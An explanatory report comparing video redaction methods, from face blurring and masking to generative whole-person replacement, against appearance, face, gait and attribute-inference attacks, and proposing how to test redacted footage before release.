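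Filming people from behind or as shadows avoids a problem that no redaction tool can solve, because there is no clear original for anyone to leak, seize or restore. This approach also covers the surroundings, but people who know the person may still recognise them. Hair and build are visible from behind, and a moving shadow can show some of a person's walk. anlen and Ivens list posture and gait among the things that can identify people, but they don't measure how well the new approach works.

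For existing footage, the experts they consulted simply advised covering faces, bodies, tattoos, licence plates and buildings with solid blocks of colour. anlen and Ivens accept that this is the safest course, but worry that a black square can take away the sense that a person is there, which even a blurred face gives viewers. They favour using pictures only where there is a clear reason to, such as real value as evidence. They also suggest asking AI tools, before releasing a picture, which details in it would help to identify someone.

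This is a considerable change for WITNESS. The group had campaigned for video platforms to offer blurring, and it welcomed YouTube's face-blurring tool when it was introduced in July 2012, according to posts in its *face blur* archive. Four years later, McPherson and colleagues trained a simple neural network to recognise faces blurred with that tool. anlen and Ivens now say that YouTube and other platforms should consider whether such tools appear to offer more protection than they can give.

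They also ask whether organisations should review the blurred pictures they have already published. New filming rules do not protect the people in those pictures, and the publisher may be unable to remove copies held elsewhere.

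## Face-only, whole-body and replacement redaction compared

An editor can redact footage by hiding only the face, hiding the whole person under a blur or a solid colour, or using a generative model to replace the person with someone who doesn't exist. Researchers have usually tested these methods one at a time, often with only a face recogniser, so their results are hard to compare. In November 2026, *Generative Video Anonymization* tested several methods against the same attacks on the same clips.

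### One test for several methods

The main test uses 50 clips from OpenHumanVid, a large collection of videos of people. Software crops images of people from 20 evenly spaced frames in each clip. The queries are crops from the original clips, and the gallery holds crops from the redacted ones. This simulates an attacker who has clear footage of someone and wants to find them in redacted footage. The test measures only linking, and a query succeeds if the top-ranked crop comes from the redacted version of the same clip.

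Earlier tests often compared footage of a person with the redacted version of the same moment, so the pose, light and background matched. Here the queries come from the first 40% of each clip and the gallery from the last 40%, which the researchers call cross-time retrieval. For gait, they compare the first half of the clip with the second.

Each attacker relies on different cues. OSNet and TransReID are ordinary re-ID models that match people by appearance. CSCI is a re-ID model for people who change clothes, and is designed to ignore colour. ArcFace recognises faces, and GaitBase recognises silhouettes of people walking. To test attribute inference, a small vision-language model labels each person's gender, age group, hair and clothing colours before and after redaction.

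The table gives Rank-1 accuracy on OpenHumanVid, with OSNet's scores in the appearance column. MOSAIC is the researchers' own replacement method. Random guessing would be right about 2% of the time.

| Treatment | Appearance | Face | Gait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original video | 95.0% | 98.4% | 83.0% |
| Face replaced | 97.5% | 22.4% | 76.6% |
| Whole person blurred | 78.7% | 68.2% | 61.7% |
| Whole person masked out in grey | 6.1% | 4.1% | 21.3% |
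| Whole person replaced (MOSAIC) | 24.5% | 4.9% | 42.6% |

Replacing the face did not lower the score of OSNet, the appearance recogniser. Its rise from 95.0% to 97.5% is well within the margin of error. This fills a gap left by the 2020 face-blur experiment, in which the faces were too small to matter much. In these clips, ArcFace could match nearly everyone by their original face.

Blurring the whole person helped little, probably because a blur leaves the colours of the clothes roughly in place. The result also depended heavily on the attacker. A version of OSNet trained only on general pictures matched 36.8% of blurred people, while the version trained for re-ID matched 78.7%. Against MOSAIC, the general version did better, matching 34.1% compared with 24.5%. A study that used only one version could have ranked the methods differently.

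Masking people out lowered the appearance score to 6.1%, close to chance, but this was partly due to how the test counts misses. The detector found a person in only eight of the masked clips, and a query counts as a miss if its person is missing from the gallery. The score is equivalent to about three clips' worth of correct matches, more than a third of those eight. The mask may have missed part of the person in some of the eight clips.

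Gait recognition scored 21.3% on masked video because the grey fill follows the outline of the body, which leaves the person's walk visible. That score may understate the risk, because the software found usable silhouettes in only 23 clips, and an attacker could simply trace the grey area. A plain rectangle reveals less. When *MIRAGE*, the smart-glasses system, put a grey box over each bystander, a silhouette recogniser scored 10.9% in a smaller test where guessing would score 11.1%.

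### What the test leaves out

The researchers ran the same attacks on 49 clips from the Belvedere Museum in Vienna, filmed with eye-tracking glasses. OSNet matched only 29.4% of people in the original footage, although it matched all of them when it could compare the same instants. The camera moves with the wearer's head, so the person in the query has probably often left the frame by the end of the clip. All the clips also come from two continuous recordings, so one visitor may appear in several of them, and the test would mark a correct match in another clip as wrong. MOSAIC lowered the score to 12.2% and masking lowered it to 9.2%, but these low scores are weak evidence of protection because the attack mostly fails on untouched video.

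With about 50 clips in each set, the scores are rough. The 95% confidence interval for MOSAIC's 24.5% runs from about 15% to 35%.

Nobody changes clothes or moves to a different place within a clip, so the results apply best to an attacker with clear footage from the same occasion, such as a bystander's video of the march. They are a poor guide to whether someone could find the woman three weeks later in different clothes. The crops also include some background, which most of the methods leave unchanged. In one museum experiment, the researchers let the generator change the scene as well, and OSNet's score fell from 12.2% to 1.6%, so some of the remaining matches may have come from the background rather than the people.

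The largest omission is an adaptive attacker. Every recogniser came off the shelf, and the researchers call adaptive attacks "a natural next step".

### Segment, plan, regenerate

MOSAIC works in three stages. First, segmentation software marks everything in each frame that looks like a human, and a VLM sorts the results into real people, people in artworks, shadows and uncertain cases. MOSAIC replaces the real people and the uncertain cases, because missing a person reveals an identity, while an unnecessary replacement removes only some scenery. It also fills gaps of up to 20 frames in each person's track and slightly enlarges the marked area.

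The next step is to plan a different identity. A VLM describes four frames, and software extracts the person's gender, age group, build, skin tone and clothing from the description. Fixed rules then set a different value for each. If the VLM described the woman in the heron jacket as young and slim, the planned replacement might be an elderly, muscular man in a leather jacket and black trousers.

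Finally, the software paints the marked area grey in every frame, and a video diffusion model fills it in according to the plan. The model generates up to 81 frames together, so the new person looks the same throughout. It gets no footage of the original person, and this seems to matter more for anonymity than the plan does. In the museum clips, OSNet's score rose from 12.2% to 23.3% when the model was given the original video. Putting the person's real attributes in the prompt raised the clothes-changing attacker's score from 16.4% to 24.4% but hardly changed OSNet's.

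The generator's output does not always match the plan. The grey area keeps the outline of the original body, and the new person often appears to be the same sex as the original. Even so, only 50.0% of the attribute labels on OpenHumanVid stayed the same after whole-body replacement, close to the 44.6% expected by chance. After face replacement, 84.6% stayed the same.

### Why a replaced person keeps the same walk

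A replacement is useful for studying behaviour only if the new person does what the original person did. The generator therefore needs the position of the limbs in each frame, taken from either the body's outline or a skeleton of joint positions, and gait recognisers use this same information.

Two other replacement methods show how close the connection is. DeepPrivacy2 replaces each person frame by frame. ReGenHuman, introduced by Sun, Barkataki and colleagues (2026), gives a video generator the original skeleton, a map of distances from the camera and a written caption. The table compares all three methods on OpenHumanVid. Pose similarity measures, from 0 to 1, how well the new person's joints match the original person's.

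| Method | Appearance | Clothes-changing | Face | Gait | Pose similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPrivacy2, whole body | 33.1% | 30.1% | 4.9% | 74.5% | 0.88 |
| ReGenHuman | 63.8% | 80.8% | 26.3% | 70.2% | 0.88 |
| MOSAIC | 24.5% | 19.5% | 4.9% | 42.6% | 0.54 |

MOSAIC reveals less about a person's gait, but it also reproduces their pose much less accurately. It clearly outperforms ReGenHuman on appearance, but its lead over DeepPrivacy2 could be due to chance, since the confidence intervals overlap.

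Experiments on skeleton data show the trade-off more directly, because the data contain no clothes or background. *MIRAGE*, unrelated to the smart-glasses system of the same name, alters recorded joint movements to hide whose they are. Its developers retrained recognisers on the altered data, once to name the action and once to identify the person. Random guessing would identify the right person 2.5% of the time.

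| Skeleton data | Action recognised | Person recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 89.1% | 75.4% |
| Earlier method that adjusts each frame separately | 88.7% | 69.4% |
| *MIRAGE* | 83.9% | 43.4% |
| Movements transferred to another person's body | 55.4% | 12.2% |

The strongest attacker still recognised 49.3% of people after *MIRAGE* was applied, and *MIRAGE*'s developers decline to call the result anonymisation. The reported figure for the smart-glasses system is better. That system rescales every skeleton to standard proportions, shifts the joints and smooths the movement. A gait recogniser's accuracy fell from 90.3% to 26.2%, even after it was retrained on the output.

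Some videos are recorded to show how a person walks. A limp that helps a doctor judge a patient's recovery can also let a colleague recognise the patient. Amar, Moured and colleagues' review of 41 studies, *SoK* (*Proceedings on Privacy Enhancing Technologies*, 2026), describes this conflict in medical video generally, where the signals that matter for diagnosis may also identify people.

### Why developers' own scores differ so much

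ReGenHuman's clothes-changing score of 80.8% is far higher than the Rank-1 of 1.4% reported by its developers, Sun and colleagues. They redacted 500 clips from CCVID and searched for the people in an unredacted gallery, using a video version of the same recogniser, CSCI. In that test, Rank-1 was 86.6% after blurring only the face, 40.0% after blurring the whole person, 29.0% after using DeepPrivacy2 and 17.4% after blacking the person out.

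The ReGenHuman paper calls the method private by construction because no pixel of the original person can reach the output, but the caption can still pass on information about their appearance. Changing "a young woman" to "an elderly woman" in a caption changed the generated person to match, so an accurate caption will tend to produce a similar-looking person. On OpenHumanVid, the VLM gave the replacement the same hair label as the original in 81.2% of clips, against 37.1% expected by chance, and the same colour of upper clothing in 70.8%, against 30.0%. This similarity probably explains much of the gap between 1.4% and 80.8%, though the two tests also used different footage, and the background stayed the same within each OpenHumanVid clip.

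StablePrivacy is designed to keep some of the original appearance. It starts from two copies of each frame, one with heavy noise and one with light noise. The first becomes the new person, and the second supplies structure that keeps the result useful for training other models. Bharadwaj and colleagues acknowledge that the lightly noised copy carries over the type and colour of clothing, but they argue that this identifies someone only if nobody else in the data is dressed alike. Someone in distinctive clothing could therefore still be identified.

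The StablePrivacy paper assumes an attacker who has clear pictures of the people and runs standard recognisers without adapting them to StablePrivacy. Against this attacker, StablePrivacy lowered Rank-1 gait recognition accuracy on MARS, a set of pedestrian videos, from 24.7% to 13.0%, while DeepPrivacy2 lowered it to 15.0%. The paper did not test face recognition or attribute inference, and it says it does not claim resistance to either.

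Redaction can seem much safer than it is if it isn't tested against an adaptive attacker, who trains on redacted pictures. *On the Importance of Conditioning for Privacy-Preserving Data Augmentation* (2025) tested replacement pictures that preserve the edges of the original. An attacker trained only on edges from ordinary pictures put the right person in the top ten in 4.9% of searches. Training on edges from redacted pictures raised this to 50.5%.

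Amar and colleagues assume a stronger opponent, one who knows the method and its settings and can either retrain a recogniser or try to reverse the alteration. They find that many studies test only recognisers trained on unprotected data, which makes the protection look better than it is. They also find that few methods were designed for places with several cameras. Developers of systems that follow customers around a shop want the same invented person on every camera, because a replacement that looks different from each angle can't be followed. But that consistency by itself links the clips. If a colleague recognised the woman by her walk in the station clip, the shared invented face would also identify her in the clip of the march.

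### What redaction costs

How much usefulness footage loses through redaction depends on what it is used for. The table gives three measures from OpenHumanVid. The first is how often an action classifier's top guess stayed the same, and the second is how many of the original people a detector could still find. The third, Fréchet video distance, uses a video-recognition network's representations to compare the redacted videos as a group with the originals. A lower number means the two groups look more alike.

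| Treatment | Same action label | People still found | Video distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face replaced | 40% | 96% | 473 |
| Whole person blurred | 14% | 81% | 1,145 |
| Whole person masked out | 12% | 8% | 1,491 |
| DeepPrivacy2, whole body | 8% | 93% | 1,488 |
| ReGenHuman | 26% | 92% | 661 |
| MOSAIC | 12% | 90% | 691 |

MOSAIC's output looks far more natural than a grey shape, but the classifier kept its original label no more often than it did after masking. That measure is unstable, since the label changed in 60% of clips when only the face was different. On a less sensitive measure, which compares all of the classifier's scores instead of only its top guess, MOSAIC scored 60.7%, masking 44.8% and ReGenHuman 77.6%. DeepPrivacy2 scores badly on video distance partly because it generates a new appearance in every frame, which makes the person flicker.

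Replacement reduces accuracy less when the redacted videos are used to train an action recogniser. Bharadwaj and colleagues trained one on redacted videos and tested it on ordinary ones. Its accuracy was 77.5% with StablePrivacy and 77.9% with DeepPrivacy2, compared with 81.3% when trained on the originals. Some of that accuracy came from the scenery, since golf, for example, can be recognised from the golf course. With the background blacked out, accuracy was 58.0% with StablePrivacy, 55.7% with DeepPrivacy2 and 64.1% with the originals.

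Sun and colleagues tested how well a vision-language model answered questions about redacted clips. On clips of people handling objects, it answered 86.4% correctly with the original video, 82.4% after ReGenHuman and 73.5% after the people were blacked out. But the questions came from the clips' captions, which may have favoured ReGenHuman because it also works from captions. On NExT-QA, an existing question set, ReGenHuman's advantage over blacking out was much smaller, at 75.4% against 73.0%, with 78.3% for the original video.

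Replacement also takes time. ReGenHuman needs about two minutes for a five-second clip on one high-end graphics processor, and MOSAIC's final stage alone takes about seven minutes a clip. MOSAIC's output is 480 pixels high, and it handles longer clips either by sampling 81 frames across the whole length or by processing them in pieces. This may be acceptable for a research archive but would be difficult for a broadcaster with an hour until the evening news.

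### Redacting the scene

None of these methods removes the hospital's name from the banner if it keeps the background. *Towards Context-Aware Image Anonymization with Multi-Agent Reasoning* describes a system that looks for such clues in still images of streets. Ordinary detectors first find the people and licence plates. A diffusion model replaces the people, and the software blurs the plates. The system leaves traffic signs unchanged because it treats them as public information.

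Three software agents then handle identifying details that depend on context. The first, built on a VLM, searches for things that could identify somebody indirectly, such as the markings on a company van or a window with a view into a room. The second outlines each item and paints over it. The first then checks the result with the finished areas blacked out, and the third decides whether to run another round, up to three in total.

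The agents found 1,107 such items in 1,525 street pictures, none of which the first stage had detected. Of these, 635 were vehicle markings and 418 were signs or other text. Nobody checked the agents' findings against human judgements, so the count doesn't show how many items would have helped to identify anyone, or how many clues the agents missed.

A separate test on 2,989 labelled pictures is less encouraging. The agents marked only 25.9% of the area that people had labelled as private, and 53.0% of the area they marked was private. A conventional detector trained on similar pictures scored 78.0% and 80.7% on the same measures. The agents did worst on faces and bodies, which a specialised detector can handle, so these figures may understate how well they find subtler clues. Even so, the agents missed too much to be used without a human editor.

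The whole process took 133.5 seconds per picture on two graphics processors. At that speed, ten seconds of video (250 frames) would take more than nine hours. The video would probably also flicker, because each frame would be repainted separately.

Removing signs and markings does not hide where a picture was taken either. The street pictures come from Cityscapes, and Jin and colleagues found that blurring text in that collection barely reduced a VLM's ability to work out the location. A system called SVIA also replaces roads and buildings, but this makes the pictures much less useful. A model that labels each part of a street scored 0.48 for agreement with its labels for the original after SVIA's changes, compared with 0.88 after the agents' changes, where 1 is perfect agreement.

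Sun and colleagues also redact everything in one version of ReGenHuman, which discards the original background and builds a new one from the distance map. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity between text in the original and redacted videos was 0.08, compared with 0.93 when only faces were blurred. The distance map keeps the shapes and layout of buildings, and the researchers did not test whether a VLM could use them to identify the location.

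### When footage has to stay truthful

For many research uses, it doesn't matter that the people are invented. A hospital that wants to train software to detect falls can use invented patients as long as the falls are realistic. But it does matter when the footage is meant to show what happened to a particular person.

Suppose the clip from the march shows a police officer pushing the woman to the ground. Viewers need to see her hands, how she falls, whether she is carrying anything and perhaps whether she is old or frail. MOSAIC would deliberately change her age, build and skin tone, so it could turn a frail woman into an athletic young man and alter how people judge the officer's use of force. Other changes happen by accident. DeepPrivacy2 put modern clothes on people in historical costume. Sun and colleagues show a nurse putting on a mask while already wearing one, and a foot in what may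 or may not be a plaster cast. Such errors are flaws in a training set, but they would falsify video evidence of an injury.

A replacement is also hard to notice. When a plain patch covers a face, viewers can see exactly what the editor has hidden, and everything outside the patch is still what the camera recorded. With a convincing synthetic person, viewers can't tell which details are real. Masking the whole body doesn't add false details either, but it may hide the push as well as the woman.

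This is a good argument for face-only redaction if the editor uses a solid fill. A blur may be reversible, and a synthetic face shows an expression she may not have had. But the argument is about accuracy, and people could still recognise her by her jacket.

The editor can reduce that risk without inventing anything, for example by covering the heron and the lanyard with the same plain colour or cutting the clip to the few seconds that matter. A court or investigator who needs more can examine the original in private, as long as the broadcaster can keep it secure. If her employer would still recognise her and she could lose her job, the broadcaster could mask her entirely and describe the push in words, or not use the clip.

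## What a test of redaction would have to measure

Before it airs the clip, the broadcaster could commission a test on volunteers to find out how often colleagues recognise people whose faces, lanyards and distinctive clothing an editor has covered. A police force that releases body-camera footage or a university that publishes street recordings could do the same. No accepted test of this kind seems to exist for video, but regulators and researchers have worked out several parts of one.

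### Existing tests and standards

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator, tells organisations to apply a "motivated intruder" test to supposedly anonymous information. The ICO's *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?* describes a reasonably competent intruder who can use the internet, libraries, public records and generative AI chatbots. The intruder also makes enquiries and may advertise for people with information to come forward, so a stranger can learn some of what a colleague knows. An organisation can run the test itself or hire outsiders, who may know of attacks it has overlooked.

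The chance of identification must be "sufficiently remote", but the ICO doesn't set a numerical threshold. Most of its examples are tables and statistics, so anyone testing video has to work out how to apply them to a person's jacket or walk. The guidance has been under review since the law changed in June 2025.

In *A False Sense of Privacy*, Hanisch, Todt and colleagues (2023) reviewed how researchers test methods of anonymising faces and gait, and found that most had borrowed their tests from work on recognition software. Those tests use large numbers of people, many of them hard to tell apart, which makes recognition harder but hiding someone easier. Hanisch and colleagues recommend testing with small groups of people who look different from each other, several kinds of recogniser, and attackers who train on anonymised data.

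Their own results support the last two recommendations. On blurred photographs of 1,000 people, most of their recognisers scored below 30%, even when given blurred examples of the people they had to recognise. A version of the face recogniser ArcFace whose network had also been trained on blurred photographs of other people scored above 60%. Eigenfaces, a much older method, was the worst on clear photographs but beat most of the others on blurred ones, so a tester can't identify the strongest attacker from scores on clear photographs.

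MediaEval, a series of benchmarks in which research teams work on the same data, also assessed how useful the footage remained. The *Overview of the MediaEval 2015 Drone Protect Task* (2015) lists three criteria: how well the redaction protects privacy, how much useful information survives, and how little the picture is spoiled. In the 2013 round, both software and human viewers scored the entries.

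Other evaluations have defined privacy narrowly. *A framework for objective evaluation of privacy filters in video surveillance* measures it only by the accuracy of face recognition, so a solid patch over the woman's face would get a perfect score even with the heron visible. *Evaluation of Human Visual Privacy Protection* (2025) describes a common alternative, in which researchers train a classifier to recognise attributes such as hair colour and gender in clear pictures, then run it on redacted ones. The classifier has not been trained on redacted pictures, and its score does not measure linking or naming.

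*De-identification of Personal Information*, a 2015 report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), found no significant efforts to measure how well redaction of photographs and video works. It suggests that a proper test could include an automated system, a trained person who doesn't know the subject, and the subject's friends or associates. Later NIST guidance, *De-Identifying Government Datasets* by Garfinkel, Near and colleagues, is about data for statistical analysis.

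International standards help with parts of such a test. ISO/IEC 30137-1 (2024) covers face and gait recognition in video surveillance, including how gallery size relates to the required performance. ISO/IEC 30137-4 (2021) specifies how to record which people, faces and body parts appear in a video, which a tester needs in order to count what a redaction tool missed. ISO/IEC 23264-1 (2021) defines terms for redaction that preserves proof of a document's authenticity. Judging by their stated scopes, none of these standards provides a test of whether redacted video hides the people in it.

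### Why closed-set Rank-1 is misleading

Most of the studies so far report Rank-1 from a closed-set search, where the right person is always in the gallery. *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025) says the same about face identification research, and links false arrests to searches for people who were not in the gallery.

Suppose a recogniser accepts 90% of true matches and wrongly accepts 0.1% of comparisons between different people. Two attackers use it to look for the woman in the heron jacket. One searches a city database, and the other searches the membership list of the campaign to save the hospital ward. Assume she is in both.

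| | City database | Campaign members |
|---|---|---|
| People in the pool | 100,000 | 200 |
| Expected true matches | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Expected false matches | about 100 | about 0.2 |
| Chance that a given match is right | 0.9 ÷ 100.9 = about 1% | 0.9 ÷ 1.1 = about 82% |

A laboratory that tested this recogniser on 1,000 people would publish a single Rank-1 figure, which would probably be too high for the attacker with the city database and too low for the one with the membership list. Hanisch and colleagues defend closed-set tests because a list of candidates makes the attacker stronger, and they argue that small groups are realistic because attackers often have other information. Their argument is a good reason to include a short list in the test, but it doesn't help estimate how often a stranger would accuse the wrong person.

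The 82% also depends on the woman being a member. If there were only an even chance of that, a match would be right about 69% of the time. If she were not a member at all, every match would be wrong, and the chance of getting at least one is

1 − (1 − f)^N

where f is the false-match rate and N the number of people in the pool. That comes to about 18% for the campaign and almost 100% for the city. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* gives this formula for face recognition, with the warning that it doesn't fit every search system, because some adjust their scores so that a bigger gallery does not produce more false alarms.

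False-match rates also vary between demographic groups. Say 150 of the 200 members are women of about the same age, and the software confuses them with each other 0.5% of the time instead of 0.1%. The expected number of false matches rises to about 0.8, and the chance that a match is right falls to about 53%. The tester should therefore measure false matches among people who resemble each other as well as across the whole group.

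Rank-1 also counts a search as a failure if the right person comes second, although an attacker could easily check five names by hand. In the gait test of the smart-glasses system *MIRAGE*, the retrained recogniser put the right person among the top five of 50 in 58% of searches, more than twice as often as it put them first.

A better linking score is the share of true matches that the attacker finds at a fixed false-alarm rate, which is how NIST compares biometric search systems. To set that rate, the tester has to include many searches for people who are not in the pool. The report should give results for pools the size of a short list, a workplace and a city. Few clients could assemble a city-sized pool, so the city figure would have to be a forecast, and the report should label it as one. *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de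 Montjoye, 2025) offers a model for predicting how the share of people correctly identified changes between a small experiment and a real population.

### Volunteers and footage

The people in the test should be about as well known as the people in the client's real footage. NIST warns that studies of public figures can make re-identification look easier than it is for private people, because much more information is available about public figures. Volunteers from several workplaces or clubs would suit a broadcaster, since their colleagues or fellow members can act as attackers.

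About half of the people in the test should be easy to pick out, for example because of an unusual walk, a visible tattoo or a hand-painted jacket. The client needs to know how well the method protects such people, and a random sample might include only one or two.

The tester films the volunteers in the same kind of scene as the client's footage and runs the client's redaction tool with its normal settings and checks. Redrawing the masks by hand would correct the missed frames, which the test is partly meant to find. The tester should also inspect the file itself, because a video file can contain a location or a camera's serial number, as NIST points out.

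The attackers then get clear reference footage of the volunteers. It should never show the same moment as the redacted clip, which would make linking too easy. Four kinds of reference footage separate the main cues:

| Reference footage | What can link it to the redacted clip |
|---|---|
| Same day and clothes, same place | Clothes, body, movement and scene |
| Same day and clothes, different place | Clothes, body and movement |
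| Another day, other clothes, same place | Body, movement and scene |
| Another day, other clothes, different place | Body and movement |

A method that passes only in the last row protects the woman from someone who has last year's holiday photographs, but not from someone who filmed the same march. Volunteers have to change their shoes and bags as well as their jackets, or matching them in the "other clothes" rows will be too easy.

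### Three reference points

A score of 60% means little without something to compare it with, so the tester should run every attack on three other versions of the test.

The first uses the original footage. If the attackers also fail on that, their failure on the redacted clips is no evidence of protection. This happened with most of the museum clips in *Generative Video Anonymization*.

In the second, the tester shuffles the volunteers' names and scores the results again, which gives the level expected from chance. Dividing one by the number of people is simpler but can be wrong. *MIRAGE* reports a chance level of 11% from shuffled names in a silhouette test of 20 people, whereas division gives 5%, probably because some people had more clips than others. The tester then reports how far each attacker scored above chance and how much of that advantage the redaction removed.

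In the third version, an editor replaces the person, their shadow and their reflection with background, leaving no outline. Anything the attackers can still work out must come from the scene, the sound or other people in the shot.

If attackers link 85% of the original clips, 60% of the redacted ones and 55% of those with the person removed, a stronger blur over the body would hardly help. The client would do better to crop the picture, cover the signs or choose another shot. If the attackers instead linked only 10% of the clips without the person, most of the remaining risk would come from the person's appearance and movement. When the reference footage comes from a different place, the linking rate for clips without the person should be close to chance. A higher rate suggests a flaw in the test, such as a different camera for each volunteer.

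### The attackers

The tester needs a separate attacker for each cue (face, clothing, body shape, gait, companions and scene) so that the client can see which cues need better redaction. Another attacker should combine all the cues, because cues that each leave many candidates can together leave only one.

*Adaptive attackers.* Hanisch and colleagues assume that an attacker will learn which method the publisher used. This is realistic for video because anyone can get most redaction tools and run them on their own pictures. In the *MIRAGE* gait test, a simple attacker that had not adapted was right 3.8% of the time, close to chance (1.9%), while a retrained attacker was right 26.2% of the time. The retrained attacker also used better software, so adaptation accounts for only part of the gap.

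Retraining a recogniser on altered pictures doesn't always help. Against CIAGAN, which replaces faces with synthetic ones, Hanisch and colleagues got their best result from a recogniser trained on clear pictures. Against some methods that add random noise, training on a mixture of clear and altered pictures worked better than training on altered pictures alone. The tester should try clear, altered and mixed training sets and report the result of the strongest recogniser. Choosing and scoring it on the same people could overstate its accuracy, so the tester can choose it using half of the volunteers and score it on the other half.

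*Vision-language agents.* At least one agent should run on a downloadable model, so that a company's refusal policy isn't mistaken for protection by redaction. Each agent gets a web search tool and a fixed budget, and it attempts every clip several times because its answers may vary. The test scores all clips, including those where the agent declined to answer, and reports wrong names separately.

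*Strangers and acquaintances.* Strangers compare the redacted clips with photographs of several candidates, who sometimes don't include the right person. Acquaintances first watch the clips without a list and name anyone they recognise. The tester doesn't tell them which colleagues took part, and includes clips of people they have never met to measure how often they name someone wrongly. They then repeat the task with a staff list, to measure how much a shortlist helps. NIST cites a similar study of medical records, in which doctors did not recognise their own patients in automatically redacted discharge summaries.

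All the attackers should say how sure they are of each name. The ICO does not treat an educated guess, even a correct one, as a disclosure, because it requires some certainty that the information is about one person and not another. A nurse can still lose her job because of a lucky guess, so the report should include uncertain names but list them separately.

### Three sets of scores

A test needs to report separate results for linking, attribute inference and naming, because a redaction method can prevent one but not another. Replacing the woman's whole body might stop software from linking her to the station clip, while the banner still reveals her town.

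| Outcome | What to report | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Linking | Share of true matches found at a fixed false-alarm rate, for each pool size and kind of reference footage | Original footage, shuffled names, person removed |
| Attribute inference | Right, wrong and declined answers as shares of all clips, for each attribute | Always giving the most common answer, person removed |
| Naming | Shares of volunteers named correctly, named wrongly and not named, for each kind of attacker | Original footage, person removed, clips of people the attacker doesn't know |

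A test has to count the attack even when the detector can't find a person in the redacted clip. When that happens, *Generative Video Anonymization* runs its attribute attacker on the spot where the person stood in the original video. Otherwise a method could score well by confusing the detector, even if a viewer could still see the person.

The most important scores depend on the client. A broadcaster hiding a source should look first at whether acquaintances can name the person. For a dataset publisher, whether someone can link the footage to other collections may matter more, because thousands of researchers will have the files and few will know anyone in them. A police force has to consider both neighbours and strangers, and attribute inference matters if a viewer could work out that a witness lives opposite the scene.

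The client should also measure how useful the footage remains, as the MediaEval tasks did. A grey screen would pass every privacy test above.

### Uncertainty and the worst-protected people

Small tests can miss serious risks. If colleagues name 5 of 50 volunteers, the measured rate is 10%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4% to 21%. If they name nobody, the true rate could still be above zero, and the upper limit depends on how many volunteers took part:

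| Volunteers, none of them named | Upper limit on the true rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 6 | 39% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

The sample size that matters is the number of people. Ten clips of a man with a limp are not ten independent tests, because the limp is in all of them. *Generative Video Anonymization* calculates its confidence intervals by drawing 10,000 random samples of the clips, with repeats allowed, and measuring how much the score varies between samples. A tester with several clips of each volunteer should instead draw volunteers at random and include all of a volunteer's clips each time that person is drawn.

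The first row of the table shows why half of the volunteers should be distinctive. If a client with 60 ordinary volunteers wanted to score the worst-protected tenth separately, it would have only six people. With 60 distinctive volunteers, it can give that group its own score.

Other people may be badly protected for reasons nobody predicted. Hanisch and colleagues looked for them by selecting the people a recogniser identified most accurately after anonymisation. For groups of 15 to 500 people, the average accuracy on the selected faces was over 10% higher than on the best of ten random selections.

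A tester who selects the people recognised most often will include some who were just unlucky. Suppose 100 volunteers each have a 10% chance of being recognised by any one viewer, and ten viewers watch each of them. On average, about one volunteer will be recognised by at least four viewers, although all 100 are equally well protected. The tester can deal with this by using one group of viewers to find the worst-protected people and a different group to score them.

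The rate for a single viewer can also greatly understate the risk that someone will recognise the woman. If each of 200 acquaintances has an independent 2% chance of recognising her, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98^200, or about 98%. The true figure would be lower because the chances are linked, since a clip that hides her well from one colleague probably hides her from others. The client should therefore ask how often at least one viewer named each volunteer, and remember that a broadcast will reach more acquaintances than the test did.

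### Setting a limit for release

No regulator has said what score is good enough. *Generative Video Anonymization* leaves the limits in its framework open because the right trade-off depends on how the footage will be released. The client therefore has to choose a limit, and should write it down before seeing any results, because it is tempting to accept whatever score the test produces.

The limit should apply to the upper end of the confidence interval for the distinctive volunteers, and to the attacker the client fears most. Suppose the broadcaster decides that the chance of any colleague naming a person must not exceed 5%. With 60 distinctive volunteers and no correct names, the upper end is just under 5%, and the method passes. One correct name would raise the upper end to about 8%, and the method would fail.

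The acceptable rate of identification depends on the release. A rate of 5% might be tolerable for shoppers in the background of a report on prices. For a source who could be killed, even 1% is very high, and to support that limit a test would have to include 300 volunteers and name none of them correctly. In that case, the editor should assume that redaction will fail and choose pictures that don't show the source at all. The number of people also matters, because a rate of 0.5% in a dataset of 10,000 pedestrians would mean 50 people named.

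A test needs a separate limit on how often viewers name the wrong person, because a method that leads them to accuse the wrong people is harmful even if nobody names the right one.

Public release calls for a stricter limit than sharing with a few researchers under contract. The ICO notes that information is almost impossible to retract once it is public, so it recommends a very robust approach.

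### When to test again

The ICO advises organisations to reassess the risk when new attacks appear, when somebody releases data that could be linked to theirs, before they give access to new recipients, and when the purpose changes. In one of its examples, a public authority releases statistics about a programme for three years but withholds them in the fourth because fewer people are taking part, a high-profile event has given others a motive to identify them, and more about them has become public. The risk of identification from an archive clip of the march could also rise if the woman later stood for parliament.

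Models improve too quickly for the client to wait for such events, as Jin and colleagues' location test showed with the jump between two versions of Gemini Flash. A sensible routine would be to keep the test clips and rerun the automated attacks whenever a clearly stronger model comes out, and at least every six months. The client must not publish the clips, because a model trained on them might recognise the volunteers from memory. The human part of the test needs repeating less often, mainly when the client changes its redaction tool or starts releasing a different kind of footage.

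If the method fails a later test, the client can change the settings for new footage, take down its own copies of old clips and warn the people in them, but it can't recall copies that others have saved. A method that only just passes is therefore a poor choice for footage that will stay online for years.

### Cost, consent and future information

A full test would be expensive, particularly the filming and the acquaintances, so the client can save money by starting with the agent and the off-the-shelf recognisers. Sixty volunteers with four clips each make 240 clips. At the $1 to $4 per attempt in Lermen and colleagues' text experiments, one round with the agent would cost between $240 and $960, though video could well cost more. The recognisers need little beyond computing time. If these attackers already name too many people, the client can improve the redaction before paying for the rest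 of the test.

One test can also cover every clip that the client redacts in the same way in similar settings. Several newsrooms could share the cost, though small organisations will still struggle to pay. For a single risky clip, the best cheap alternative is to show it to the person in it, who knows which colleagues might recognise their jacket. The ICO suggests consulting groups that represent the people concerned, such as trade unions, about how harmful identification would be.

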